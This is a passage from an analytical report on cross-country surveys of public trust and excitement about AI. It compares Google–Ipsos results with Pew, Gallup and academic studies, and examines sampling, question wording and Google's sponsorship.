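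The American sample was recruited differently, but this probably doesn't explain the low US figures. Canadians, who were recruited from opt-in sources, trusted AI's accuracy slightly less (38%) than Americans did and were about as willing to hand it tasks.

### Argentina, South Korea and Singapore

Income predicts several of these results poorly. South Korea (79%) and Singapore (77%) are rich, but larger shares of their respondents trusted AI's accuracy than in Mexico (70%) or Argentina (56%). The United Arab Emirates, also rich, ranked second to Nigeria at 87%. Without these three rich countries, the average for the high-income countries falls from 55% to 48%.

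Trust levels in Argentina look more like those in a European country. There, 56% trusted AI for accuracy, the same as in Poland and below Spain's 63%. Argentines were less likely to trust AI with personal tasks (39%) than respondents in Britain, Ireland, Australia or Japan. On accuracy, the gap between Argentina and Nigeria is 38 points, more than twice the gap between Argentina and the United States.

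Nor is there a common Asian pattern. Japan, at 48%, is level with Italy and about 30 points below South Korea and Singapore.

Excitement about AI is more closely related to a country's income. In each developing country surveyed, at least 58% of respondents were more excited than concerned. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates were the only rich countries to reach that level.

### Companies and governments

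Many more Nigerian respondents had confidence in technology companies (94%) than in their own government (68%). The shares with "a lot of" or "total" confidence were 73% and 37%, the widest gap in the survey, so Nigerians did not simply approve of everything on the list.

Companies scored higher than governments in 19 of the 21 countries. The gap was 25 points in France, about the same as in Nigeria, and 32 in Japan. The exceptions were the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, where the two were nearly equal. The gap was also small in India, with 90% for companies and 86% for the government.

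"At least some confidence" is a generous standard because it includes people who chose the middle answer, "some." Of the 48% of Americans who met it for technology companies, most chose that answer (35% of all respondents). Only 13% had more than "some" confidence in the companies, and only 7% had that much in the government.

Developing and rich countries also differ least in their trust in governments. The averages are 11 points apart, compared with 22 for trust in AI's accuracy. Brazil (59%), South Africa (58%) and Argentina (51%) are in the same range as Australia (59%), Spain (54%) and Ireland (54%).

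Pew has asked a related question about which governments people trust to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union than trusted the United States or China. In 2026, Pew found that people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the United States or the EU, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). The Google–Ipsos survey asked only about people's own governments, so it can't show whether trust in AI extends to foreign regulators.

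### Does "excited" mean the same everywhere?

Ipsos also asked people to pick from a list up to three emotions that best described how they felt about what AI will be like in five years. Their choices fit the accuracy results well. In France, 48% of respondents picked "distrusting", as did 36% in the United States, compared with 26% in Argentina, 11% in South Korea, 4% in India and 3% in Nigeria.

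The results for "excited" are much stranger:

| | More excited than concerned | Picked "excited" from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 80% | 44% |
| South Korea | 65% | 11% |
| Argentina | 58% | 13% |
| Germany | 47% | 4% |
| Japan | 44% | 35% |
| United States | 33% | 12% |

Germans were more likely than Japanese respondents to be on the excited side of the first question, but Japanese respondents were almost nine times as likely to pick "excited" from the list. Some difference between the two questions is natural, because the list also offered "interested", "hopeful" and "optimistic". But those extra options can't easily explain such a large gap between the two countries.

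Translation is a likely cause. A common German word for "excited", *aufgeregt*, can also mean "nervous". The topline gives only the English wording, so it is unclear which word German respondents saw. The first question's phrase, "excited about the possibilities", is less ambiguous than "excited" alone. Even so, a few points' difference in excitement between countries with different languages means little.

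### What Pew found with a neutral answer

Pew's 2025 survey covered 25 countries. Interviewers spoke to people face to face in Nigeria, India, Argentina, Kenya and elsewhere, so people without internet access could take part. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

Few people anywhere were mainly excited when they could also answer that they were equally concerned and excited. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across the 25 countries, a median of 16% were mainly excited, 34% were mainly concerned, and 42% were equally both. "Equally" was the most common answer in 15 countries, and "more excited" was not the most common answer in any country.

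Israel had the largest share of people who were mainly excited about AI, at 29%, followed by South Korea and Sweden at 22% each. The share was 20% in Nigeria and 10% in the United States, according to the website Gondola. Nigerians were thus twice as likely as Americans to be mainly excited, a ratio similar to that in the Google–Ipsos survey (80% against 33%). But mainly excited Nigerians were a small minority, and their share was slightly lower than Sweden's.

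Pew asked again in 2026, surveying more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, describes concern as especially widespread in high-income countries. According to АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, people who were mainly excited outnumbered those mainly concerned in three developing countries (Ghana, Nigeria and Bangladesh) and two rich ones (Israel and South Korea).

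The next table compares the two organisations' results where both have published a figure. Pew's US figures come from the topline of its June 2026 poll (Pew Research Center, 2026), and those for concern in South Korea and India come from Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

| | Google–Ipsos, more excited | Google–Ipsos, more concerned | Pew, more excited | Pew, more concerned |
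|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33% | 66% | 9% (2026) | 52% (2026) |
| Canada | 34% | 65% | 9% (2025) | 50% (2026) |
| Australia | 47% | 53% | | 53% (2026) |
| Italy | 50% | 50% | | 50% (2025) |
| Brazil | 61% | 38% | | 52% (2026) |
| South Korea | 65% | 34% | 21% (2026) | 16% (2025) |
| India | 69% | 31% | | 19% (2025) |
| Nigeria | 80% | 20% | 25% (2026) | Below 25% (2026) |

In both, Americans and Canadians are among the most worried about AI, and Nigerians, Indians and South Koreans are among the least. That part of the Google–Ipsos result does not depend on online panels.

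### How much of the excitement comes from the wording?

Pew and Ipsos both used random samples in the United States, so comparing their results there shows the effect of removing the neutral answer. In June 2025, 10% of Americans told Pew that they were mainly excited, 50% that they were mainly concerned, and 38% that they were equally both. A few months later, Ipsos offered no neutral answer and found 33% on the excited side. If opinion didn't change in between, about three in five of the people who would have answered "equally both" chose the excited side instead (23 of 38 percentage points).

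The same shift would not turn Pew's Nigerian result into Google's. In 2026, 25% of Nigerians were mainly excited and fewer than that were mainly concerned, so between 50% and 75% gave some other answer or none. If three in five of those leaned towards excitement, the total would be between

25% + 0.6 × 50% = 55%

and

25% + 0.6 × 75% = 70%.

The Google–Ipsos figure is 80%. One reason may be that undecided Nigerians lean towards excitement more than undecided Americans do. Another likely reason is that Ipsos reached only people who were online, and Poushter and colleagues found that people who use the internet less often are particularly likely to be mainly concerned.

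In Brazil, wording can't explain the gap between the two surveys. Pew found 52% of Brazilians mainly concerned about AI in 2026, even though they could have answered "equally". Those people should also choose the concerned side when there is no neutral answer, so the Google–Ipsos survey should have found at least 52% concerned, but it found only 38%. Timing doesn't explain the gap either, since Pew had already found about half of Brazilians mainly concerned in spring 2025, before Ipsos did its fieldwork, and the 2026 result came after it.

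People who are offline could close a gap of 14 points only if there were enough of them. Suppose that every offline Brazilian is mainly concerned, and that 38% of those online are. To reach 52% overall, the share online, *s*, would have to satisfy

0.38*s* + (1 − *s*) = 0.52,

which gives an *s* of 0.77. If more than 77% of Brazilian adults are online, or if some offline people are not mainly concerned, the sample itself must have been more enthusiastic than other Brazilians online.

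The figures for Australia and Italy are weaker evidence of the same pattern. In both countries, the Google–Ipsos figure for concern equals Pew's minimum, as if nobody in the middle had leaned towards concern, whereas about two in five did in the United States. In rich countries too, then, members of opt-in panels may feel more positive about AI than their compatriots, which would make Americans look more exceptional in the Google–Ipsos survey than they are. Canada is evidence against a general rule, because its figures are almost the same as the American ones in both surveys.

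### Who has heard of AI?

Pew also found that many people in developing countries know little about AI. In 2025, only 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about it (Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*). The share was lowest in Kenya, at 12%, and highest in Japan, at 53%, as IT-Online reported.

The Google–Ipsos survey found the opposite order for these countries. In India, 39% of respondents said they felt they knew "a lot" about AI tools, the highest share of any country surveyed, compared with 4% in Japan, the lowest.

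The questions differ, since a person can hear about AI on the news every day and still feel ignorant about it. Japanese respondents also tend to avoid the strongest answer. But that tendency doesn't explain why 39% of Indian respondents felt they knew a lot about AI when only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about it. Either the online sample was far better informed than the country as a whole, or many respondents overstated their knowledge, and probably both are true.

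A country can also rank low for worry about AI either because its people are confident in it or because most of them have not heard or thought much about it. In Pew's 2026 survey, for example, only 10% of Bangladeshis were mainly excited about AI, and even fewer were mainly concerned. At least 80% must therefore have been equally excited and concerned or have given no opinion.

### Fear for jobs

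Pew's results on jobs are less favourable to AI than those of the Google–Ipsos survey, but the two disagree less than they appear to because they asked different questions. Ipsos asked respondents to choose between the statement that AI in the workplace will create jobs and new ways of working, "ultimately helping workers", and the statement that it will eliminate jobs and disrupt industries, "ultimately hurting workers". Pew asked whether AI would lead to more jobs or fewer.

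| | Google–Ipsos, helps workers | Google–Ipsos, hurts workers | Pew 2026, fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29% | 67% | 71% |
| Canada | 32% | 68% | 61% |
| United Kingdom | 38% | 62% | 61% |
| France | 42% | 58% | 60% |
| Australia | 43% | 57% | 76% |
| South Korea | 63% | 37% | 76% |
| Nigeria | 73% | 27% | 26% |

The two surveys found similar shares of pessimists in Nigeria, 27% in Google–Ipsos and 26% in Pew, but very different shares of optimists, 73% and 27%. In Pew's survey, nearly half of Nigerians chose neither side on whether AI will create more jobs than it destroys. Nigeria was still the only one of the 37 countries where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by one point. Some of the 73% in the Google–Ipsos survey seem to have had no firm expectation and chosen the more hopeful of the only two statements offered.

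South Korea is the odd case. Three-quarters of South Koreans expected fewer jobs, but 63% of those in the Google–Ipsos survey chose the statement that AI would help workers. Nearly everyone there is online, so the survey's lack of offline people can't explain the difference. Ipsos' statements combined the number of jobs with their quality, and someone could believe that AI will lead to fewer but better jobs. South Koreans were also among the least worried about AI in general, even though they tied with Australians as the most likely to expect job losses.

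The same is true of South Africa in the Google–Ipsos survey, where 78% trusted AI's accuracy but 55% thought it would hurt workers. That share was higher than in Japan or Singapore and the same as in Spain. Argentines were evenly split.

On average, 41% of respondents in the developing countries expected AI to harm workers, compared with 54% in the high-income countries. Pew also found that people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income ones to expect AI to cut jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

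In all 37 countries, including those where people worry less about AI, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it, according to АПН. Pakistanis were the most hopeful, but only 24% of them thought the gap would narrow. In most countries, the share was 10% or less.

### Why Gallup found optimism and Pew found concern

Gallup's World Poll, which also includes people who are offline, found more optimism than concern in its first results on AI, Diego-Rosell reported. Negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories. Pew, by contrast, found more concern than excitement in most of the countries it surveyed.

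Gallup and Pew polled different sets of countries and asked different questions. Someone who feels hopeful about AI would count as positive in Gallup's poll, but could also tell Pew that they are as concerned as they are excited. An average across countries is therefore not much use without the exact question. The order of the countries is more informative, and all three surveys find that worry is high in Western countries, with the United States an extreme case.

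Egypt and the Palestinian territories are the exceptions that matter for the claim that people in developing countries trust AI more, because neither is high-income. Neither was in the Google–Ipsos survey, whose only Arab country was the wealthy United Arab Emirates. Including Egypt instead of the Emirates would have shown a less uniform pattern outside the West. Gallup also found that trust in AI varies widely between countries.

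Ipsos also runs its own annual survey, the AI Monitor, which covered 32 countries in 2026. It measures excitement and nervousness separately, so people can report both. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports almost equal levels of the two and notes that they often occur in the same people. Among those under 35, 56% were excited and 52% were nervous (Ipsos (2026)). These add up to 108%, so at least 8% must have been both, and the true overlap is probably much larger.

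The Google–Ipsos question made people with mixed feelings choose between excitement and concern. In Nigeria, 80% of respondents were counted as excited, but this includes 44% who were also "somewhat concerned about the risks". Only 36% chose excitement alone, compared with 6% in the United States.

### Optimism in Southeast Asia, worry in the Philippines

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), combines several large surveys, including the AI Monitor, Pew's polls and a global study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. It concludes that people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. People in North America and Europe expect less from AI and are more sceptical. The pattern follows region more than income, since Southeast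 Asia includes both rich Singapore and much poorer countries. Some of the report's data come from Ipsos, so it does not confirm the Google–Ipsos survey fully independently.

In the Philippines, which is not a rich country, people's views of AI depend heavily on what it is used for. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyses 2024 data from 29 countries in the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes asked people in each country the same questions about particular uses of AI rather than about AI in general.

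About six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57% were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with a robot performing an operation. Filipinos were the most worried about all three. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robot surgery. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and cars but close to average on surgery.

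High trust in AI's information, as in Nigeria or India, doesn't show that people there would accept AI in more dangerous roles. A driverless car or surgical robot can kill someone, whereas a wrong answer from a chatbot usually does less harm.

Bautista and colleagues also measured how much a person's country matters. Differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and the rest was between people in the same country. A similar calculation is possible for trust in AI's accuracy in the Google–Ipsos survey, treating each person as either trusting or not. With an average of 61% across the 21 countries, the total variance is

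0.61 × 0.39 ≈ 0.24.

The variance between the 21 countries' results is about 0.03, or 13% of the total variance. That is roughly twice the share in the social survey, although the questions and countries differ. So even in a survey known for its contrasts between countries, most of the disagreement about AI is between people in the same country.

### Would the lead in trust survive a better sample?

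Less outside evidence supports the survey's results on trust in AI's accuracy than its results on worry. Pew asked about excitement, jobs and regulation, but not about whether people believe AI's answers. It is still possible to calculate how much including the offline population that the survey missed could lower the Google–Ipsos figures.

The most pessimistic assumption is that nobody offline trusts AI. If 55% of Nigerian adults are online, about 52% of all Nigerian adults (94% × 55%) would trust its accuracy. With 60% of Indians online, the Indian figure would also be about 52% (86% × 60%). Both are 11 points above the American 41%. The same calculation for excitement about AI gives 44% in Nigeria and 41% in India, against 33% in the United States.

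The true figures should be higher, because some people who are offline would presumably trust AI if they had access to it. This makes the lead in trust more robust than the lead in use, since almost everyone offline can reasonably be counted as a non-user.

This conclusion would be weaker if panel members view AI more favorably than other people online. Under the pessimistic assumption that nobody offline trusts AI, Nigeria would fall to the American level if trust among all Nigerians online were about 75% instead of 94%. India would fall to that level at 68% instead of 86%. Errors of 18 or 19 points are large, but Brazil's figure for concern seems to be at least 14 points too low. The two countries would lose their lead only if errors of 18 or 19 points coincided with a total lack of trust offline, which is unlikely in either country.

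## Why might trust in AI differ between countries?

No single explanation fits all the countries. Using AI, expecting to gain from it and having confidence in the government are all associated with a better opinion of AI, but nobody has shown that any of them causes it. Other explanations, such as media coverage, are still conjecture. Some of the difference may also come from the use of online panels and from how people in different countries tend to answer surveys, so the real differences may be smaller than the Google–Ipsos figures suggest.

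### Does using AI make people like it?

People may become less afraid of AI once a chatbot has helped them with something. *Global AI Optimism Increases as Usage Grows* (Walker, 2025), a post by Google's president of global affairs, linked improving attitudes to growing use. Google reports that in the third wave of the survey, 69% of AI users were more excited than concerned, compared with 29% of non-users.

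Applying these two rates to each country's generative AI use shows how excited its people would be if countries differed only in use. For the United States and Nigeria, this gives

0.40 × 69% + 0.60 × 29% = 45%

and

0.84 × 69% + 0.16 × 29% = 63%.

The actual figures are 33% and 80%, a gap of 47 points. AI use would account for about 18 of those points, even if it caused all of the extra excitement among users.

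| | Generative AI use | Predicted excitement | Actual excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 45% | 33% |
| Japan | 42% | 46% | 44% |
| Canada | 52% | 50% | 34% |
| Spain | 64% | 55% | 46% |
| South Korea | 64% | 55% | 65% |
| Mexico | 66% | 55% | 69% |
| India | 83% | 62% | 69% |
| Nigeria | 84% | 63% | 80% |

The prediction is close for Japan but far off for Canada and Mexico. Spain and South Korea have the same rate of use, yet their excitement differs by 19 points. Across all 21 countries, excitement is almost 9 points higher for every 10 extra points of use, but the gap between users and non-users would account for only 4 of those points. Countries with high use must therefore also differ in some other way that matters for excitement.

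Even the 18 points may be an overestimate, because people who already like AI are more likely to try it. Gallup found that frequent users generally trust AI more and worry less, but its researcher Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that "we do not know which direction that relationship runs". *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports the same link between familiarity and trust in the United States and India, but these findings are also correlations.

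As AI spread between 2025 and 2026, the share of people excited by AI products fell in 19 of the 28 countries that the Ipsos AI Monitor covered in both years. It fell by 5 points in the United States and by 8 in Germany and Britain. This suggests that using AI doesn't necessarily make people enthusiastic about it. Daily use doesn't remove worry either. According to Begeek, 68% of daily users in the United States told Gallup that they were worried.

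### Do people expect to gain more from AI?

In Nigeria, 78% of respondents to the Google–Ipsos survey thought "people like me" were very likely to benefit from AI, compared with 13% in the United States. Nigerians choose extreme answers more often, but the gap is still large when "somewhat likely" answers are included (94% against 49%). More Nigerians thought people like themselves were very likely to benefit than thought the same of society as a whole (78% against 71%), and so did more Indians (50% against 42%). Americans were slightly more optimistic about society (15%) than about people like themselves (13%).

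One possible reason is that AI is more useful where alternatives are scarce. An American student might compare a chatbot with a human tutor, while a Nigerian student might have no tutor to compare it with. The same could apply to doctors and business advisers.

A 2026 survey of young adults fits this idea (allAfrica, 2026). The charity Restless Development and researchers from Makerere and Cambridge universities surveyed 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries, including Nigeria and India, and added Britain for comparison. Nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education. Half expected better work or economic opportunities within five years, although only 14% earned money directly from AI tools.

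These young people were probably keener on AI than most people in their countries, since two-thirds used it every day. But depending on the country, 32% to 50% worried about AI's effect on their income, and daily users worried more than others about who owns their data and how powerful AI companies are. Some complained that AI handles Shona and Luganda badly, so it may work worst for the people who have the fewest alternatives.

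The survey didn't test whether people with less access to teachers or doctors were more enthusiastic. The Google–Ipsos survey allows a rough test, because Ipsos asked half its respondents how excited they were about eight uses of AI. If scarcity mattered most, Nigerians' lead in excitement should be largest for services that are hard to get in Nigeria. The table shows the shares of respondents who were "very" or "extremely" excited.

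| Use of AI | US | Nigeria | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for small businesses and startups | 19% | 82% | 63 |
| Creating images, audio and video | 17% | 79% | 62 |
| Agents that perform actions across apps | 15% | 73% | 58 |
| Cybersecurity | 21% | 79% | 58 |
| Tutors or homework helpers | 20% | 76% | 56 |
| AI companions | 9% | 65% | 56 |
| Personal assistants for shopping and planning | 18% | 72% | 54 |
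| Medical diagnosis | 30% | 69% | 39 |

Support for small businesses fits the prediction, but medical diagnosis has the smallest gap, even though Nigeria has far fewer doctors per person than the United States. The gap for tutors is no larger than for AI companions. Nigerian respondents seem enthusiastic about AI in general, not particularly about using it for scarce services.

South Korea also fits poorly with the idea that people are excited about AI because they expect to benefit from it. Only 19% of South Koreans thought people like them were very likely to benefit, but 65% were more excited than concerned. A link between expecting to benefit and being excited would also explain little, because the two attitudes are so similar. A better test would compare excitement with something other than people's opinions, such as the number of doctors or teachers in their area.

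### Are younger populations more enthusiastic?

Nigeria and India have much younger populations than the United States or Japan. Digital Watch's *Most people more worried than excited about AI* summarises Pew's finding that young adults are more enthusiastic about AI and older people more concerned. If so, a younger country should be more enthusiastic than an older one, even if people of the same age have the same views everywhere.

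Age can explain only a small part of the difference. In the AI Monitor, 56% of people under 35 said AI products excited them, compared with 51% of all respondents. If nothing else differed, a country where everyone was under 35 would be only about 5 points above the average. The gap between India (79%) and the United States (33%) was 46 points. In South Korea, 74% of respondents were excited, even though the country has one of the world's oldest populations.

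Research on age and attitudes to AI is also inconsistent. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, a study of several countries, found that older people trusted algorithms less, but notes that earlier studies found the opposite. The AI Monitor's introduction describes under-35s as the most excited group, but its summary describes younger people as "less excited".

### Are fewer jobs at risk?

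People in poorer countries might have less reason to see AI as a threat, because AI can do less of a farmer's or street trader's job than of an office worker's. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. These figures include both jobs that AI could make more productive and jobs it could replace.

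But people's expectations for their own jobs don't follow this pattern. In the AI Monitor, 58% of respondents in India, 46% in South Africa and 42% in Brazil thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years, compared with 25% in the United States and 20% in Canada. People in these three developing countries were also more excited about AI.

Low exposure of jobs to AI may not explain the enthusiasm of the people Ipsos surveyed, because online surveys miss many of the people whose jobs AI is least likely to affect. A low national estimate of job exposure in India depends heavily on farmers and labourers, while an online panel probably contains many office workers. Job exposure could still matter in Pew's surveys, which include people who are offline and in which few Nigerians expected job losses.

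Losing a job may also mean different things in different countries. In India, 63% of respondents expected AI to make their job better, which means many must have expected AI both to improve their job and to replace it. Some may have hoped for better work, and others may simply have agreed with both questions.

Labour practices could also affect trust in AI. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool*, a paper on attitudes to ChatGPT, cites a study in which Japanese participants feared losing their jobs to AI less than Swedish participants did. The suggested reason is that Japanese employers are less inclined to dismiss workers when they adopt AI. Yet in the AI Monitor, 36% of Japanese respondents expected AI to replace their job, compared with 15% of Swedish respondents. These results are compatible only if expecting to be replaced is quite different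 from fearing it.

### Does trust in institutions carry over to AI?

People who trust their government to control a new technology have less reason to fear it. Ipsos describes the United States as an outlier in the AI Monitor, with low trust in the government to regulate AI and high nervousness about the technology. Americans in the Google–Ipsos survey also had far less confidence in their government to oversee AI than Nigerians or Indians did.

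Excitement about AI doesn't always rise with confidence in government. Canadian respondents had much more confidence in their government than Americans did (53% against 31%) but were about as excited about AI (34% against 33%). French respondents had slightly less confidence in their government (29%) than Americans did, but more of them were excited about AI (43%).

General trust in institutions may matter less than trust in the rules for AI. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compared Denmark and Romania, which have the highest and lowest generative AI use in the European Union, and found no simple match between trust in institutions and trust in AI. It also cites a statistical model from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which pooled respondents from many countries and found that confidence in how AI is governed had the closest link with trust in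 AI. The direction of cause and effect is uncertain, since people who like AI may also assume that it is well governed.

Ipsos also argues that the real divide is between countries trying to protect the status quo and countries hoping to change it. People who think their system is broken may see AI as a shortcut to a better one. This is in tension with the first argument, because such people usually don't trust the institutions that run the system.

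Some of Ipsos's own data support the idea. The AI Monitor asked whether people trusted AI not to discriminate, and whether they trusted other people not to:

| | Trust AI not to discriminate | Trust people not to discriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 57% | 31% |
| Argentina | 63% | 39% |
| Mexico | 70% | 56% |
| India | 80% | 81% |
| United States | 41% | 38% |
| Japan | 42% | 28% |

Respondents in the three Latin American countries see AI as fairer than the people it might replace, while Americans see little difference. But Indians trust AI and people equally, and Japanese respondents prefer AI by a wide margin without being especially excited about it.

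Another result counts against the status quo argument. Ipsos reports a strong link between excitement about AI and the belief that it will improve the national economy, but a much weaker link between that belief and thinking the economy is rigged. If people embraced AI to escape a rigged system, the second link should be strong too.

### Does knowing less about AI make it more appealing?

AI may seem more impressive to people who don't know how it works. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report seven studies and conclude that people who know less about AI tend to be more inclined to use it. They argue that a machine writing a poem seems magical to someone who thinks poetry takes human feeling, and less so to someone who knows that the machine relies on patterns in data.

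In one study, 234 American students took a 25-question test on AI and then said how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments. Students with lower scores were willing to use it more. In another study, of 1,006 American adults, people with lower scores more strongly preferred AI to a human for five tasks, and their tendency to see AI as magical accounted statistically for part of the link.

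In the last study, some participants judged tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as emotion or humour, and others judged tasks that don't. People who knew less about AI were more receptive to it for the first kind of task but less receptive for the second. This supports the explanation about magic, but the researchers never compared people they had taught about AI with people they hadn't, so the results don't show that learning about AI makes people less keen on it.

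One of the seven studies, by Tully and colleagues, compared 27 countries. They measured literacy with an index of AI "talent" and receptivity with an Ipsos survey from late 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Receptivity was the average share of people who agreed with four positive statements about AI. A doubling of a country's talent score was associated with a drop in receptivity of about 6 points (8.80 × ln 2 = 6.1).

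Richer countries tend to have both more AI talent and more sceptical populations, so the researchers then adjusted for the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The drop shrank to 3.6 points but remained statistically significant. Less developed countries were also more receptive, with a country 0.1 lower on the index (which runs from 0 to 1) scoring about 8 points higher. When the researchers entered the index's three parts separately, only schooling had a clear link with receptivity.

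The talent index relies on measures like AI job titles, programming activity and online courses, so it describes a country's specialists better than its general public. This is an important weakness in the comparison, because a country could have many AI engineers and a population that knows very little about AI.

Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth*, reanalysed another of the seven studies, in which 401 people had reported how often they used five kinds of AI tool. The overall link between lower literacy and more use remained. But for writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it was weak and not statistically significant after adjustment for age, income and other traits, though it became significant with the original study's adjustments. The link was much stronger for less familiar tools, such as image generators and health apps. This weakens the case that low literacy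 explains high chatbot use, although it isn't a failed replication, because the reanalysis used the same data.

Willingness to use AI also differs from trust in it. Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, even though they thought it less capable and feared it more. Nigerian respondents don't fit this pattern well, because they trusted AI's accuracy more than Americans did and were less concerned. People in emerging economies also reported more AI training and literacy than people in advanced ones in Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, which covers 47 countries. However, self-reported knowledge may differ considerably from test scores.

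People may trust AI until they catch it making mistakes. In the AI Monitor, 63% of Indian respondents said they didn't check AI tools' work because they trusted the tools, compared with 23% of Americans. People who don't check will find fewer errors, which could keep their trust high, but these studies did not test this.

### Is it media coverage or politics?

Nervousness about AI is especially common in English-speaking countries. In the AI Monitor, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United States, Ireland and Britain took six of the top seven places, with 62% to 67% of respondents saying that AI products made them nervous. The figure was lower in other wealthy countries (49% in France, 41% in Germany and 31% in Japan), so wealth alone can't be the reason.

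English-speaking countries share news, films and social media, which could spread the same worries. But India was also among the seven most nervous countries, at 63%, although 79% of its respondents were excited. Many Indians probably answered in English, so the word "nervous" may partly explain the pattern. If its translations suggest a stronger or weaker feeling, English-speaking countries would stand out even if opinion were the same everywhere.

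Low excitement about AI is common in much of the West, not only in English-speaking countries. France and the United States were both at 33%, and Germany was at 37%. High nervousness is more typical of the West's English-speaking countries.

Whether one rich country appears to trust AI more than another can depend on the question. *Beyond the machine*, a study of Britain and Japan, asked people in November 2024 how much they trusted AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.4 in Japan and 2.5 in Britain. In the Google–Ipsos survey, the two countries had almost the same level of trust in AI's accuracy.

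Gault suggests that warnings from AI company insiders and stories about AI escaping control have frightened Americans. But warnings from 2026 can't explain results from autumn 2025. Ipsos also found that most of the increase in nervousness since 2022 came in a single year, around the release of ChatGPT.

American politics may contribute to Americans' nervousness about AI. Ipsos notes that nearly all Americans want the government to play some role in AI, while the Trump administration's stated policy had been not to regulate it. But this doesn't easily explain similar levels of nervousness in Canada, Australia and Britain, which have different governments. Diego-Rosell suggests more broadly that people who are stressed or worried for other reasons may react more negatively to AI, though he adds that Gallup's data can't separate feelings about AI from people's wider circumstances.

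None of these surveys measured what people had read or watched about AI. A proper test would compare the tone of coverage in many countries with later changes in opinion.

### Can the explanations be told apart?

Country averages can't show which of the possible causes matter, because those causes tend to occur together. The table shows how closely four answers in the Google–Ipsos survey correlate with excitement about AI across the 21 countries. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

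| Share of respondents in each country | Correlation with excitement |
|---|---|
| Used generative AI in the past year | 0.87 |
| Think people like them are very likely to benefit | 0.86 |
| Feel they know "some" or "a lot" about AI | 0.84 |
| Have at least some confidence in the government to oversee AI | 0.72 |

The first three are almost equally good predictors, and 21 countries are too few to rank them. All the answers come from the same respondents, so a panel unusually keen on AI would give higher answers to every question, which would strengthen the correlations.

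Studies of individuals can better explain differences in trust, because they can compare people who differ in one respect but are similar in others. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* used a model that accounts for both personal traits and country, and found lower trust in Japan, the United States and Britain. The estimates for India and Brazil were positive but not statistically significant, so the high trust that other surveys report there may depend partly on the method.

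To find out whether use leads to trust, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, starting before they first use AI. They could go further by giving a randomly chosen group free access and comparing the group's opinions with everyone else's a few months later.

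## How did Google's role affect the questions and the reporting?

Google's role seems to have affected the policy questions and the summaries more than the results on use and trust. In the main policy question, respondents chose between protecting industries and making progress in fields such as medicine. Google reported their answers as views on regulation in general. Ipsos published enough detail for anyone to check this. Some press coverage added further errors.

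### Google's interest in the results

Google sells AI products and takes part in debates about AI regulation, so a survey showing eager users and little demand for regulation helps it. Gomes announced the education results in a post that also promotes Gemini for Education, NotebookLM and other Google products. The survey is part of the Digital Futures Project, which Google set up partly to "foster debate on public policy solutions", with $20 million in grants to think tanks and universities.

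Ipsos published the questionnaire, the results for each country and the method. Readers can see most of the survey's weaknesses only because of these documents. Ipsos also asked about things an AI company might prefer to avoid, including job losses, biased medical data and the destruction of humanity. Respondents rated eight benefits and eight harms, and concern about criminals and other bad actors using AI had the highest average score (7.5 out of 10).

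The American results are also unfavorable to the industry. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. The two-to-one negative-to-positive ratio in the Google–Ipsos survey falls between Pew's (52% to 9%) and Quinnipiac University's (55% to 34%). Roser excluded opt-in panel polls because they can give badly biased results. Under that rule, only the American part of the Google–Ipsos survey would have qualified.

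### How wording can move answers

Several of the policy questions required respondents to pick one of two statements. Ipsos softened this by asking which statement they agreed with more, "even if neither is exactly right". But people with mixed views still had to choose a side. In Pew's surveys, nearly two in five Americans chose the middle answer when one was available.

Suppose that 30% of people firmly put innovation first, 30% firmly put regulation first, and 40% want both or have no settled view. If the two statements are equally attractive, the 40% divide evenly and the result is 50% to 50%. If innovation sounds better and 70% of the undecided choose it, its share becomes

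30% + 0.7 × 40% = 58%.

Nobody has changed their mind, but the pollster can now report a clear majority.

A fair forced choice therefore offers two opposite views of the same thing, in similar language. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, one statement was that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose "by replacing human beings in most tasks". The other was that AI will let people find greater purpose "by freeing human beings from most routine tasks". Both statements include a reason and a result. Of the respondents, 64% chose the first.

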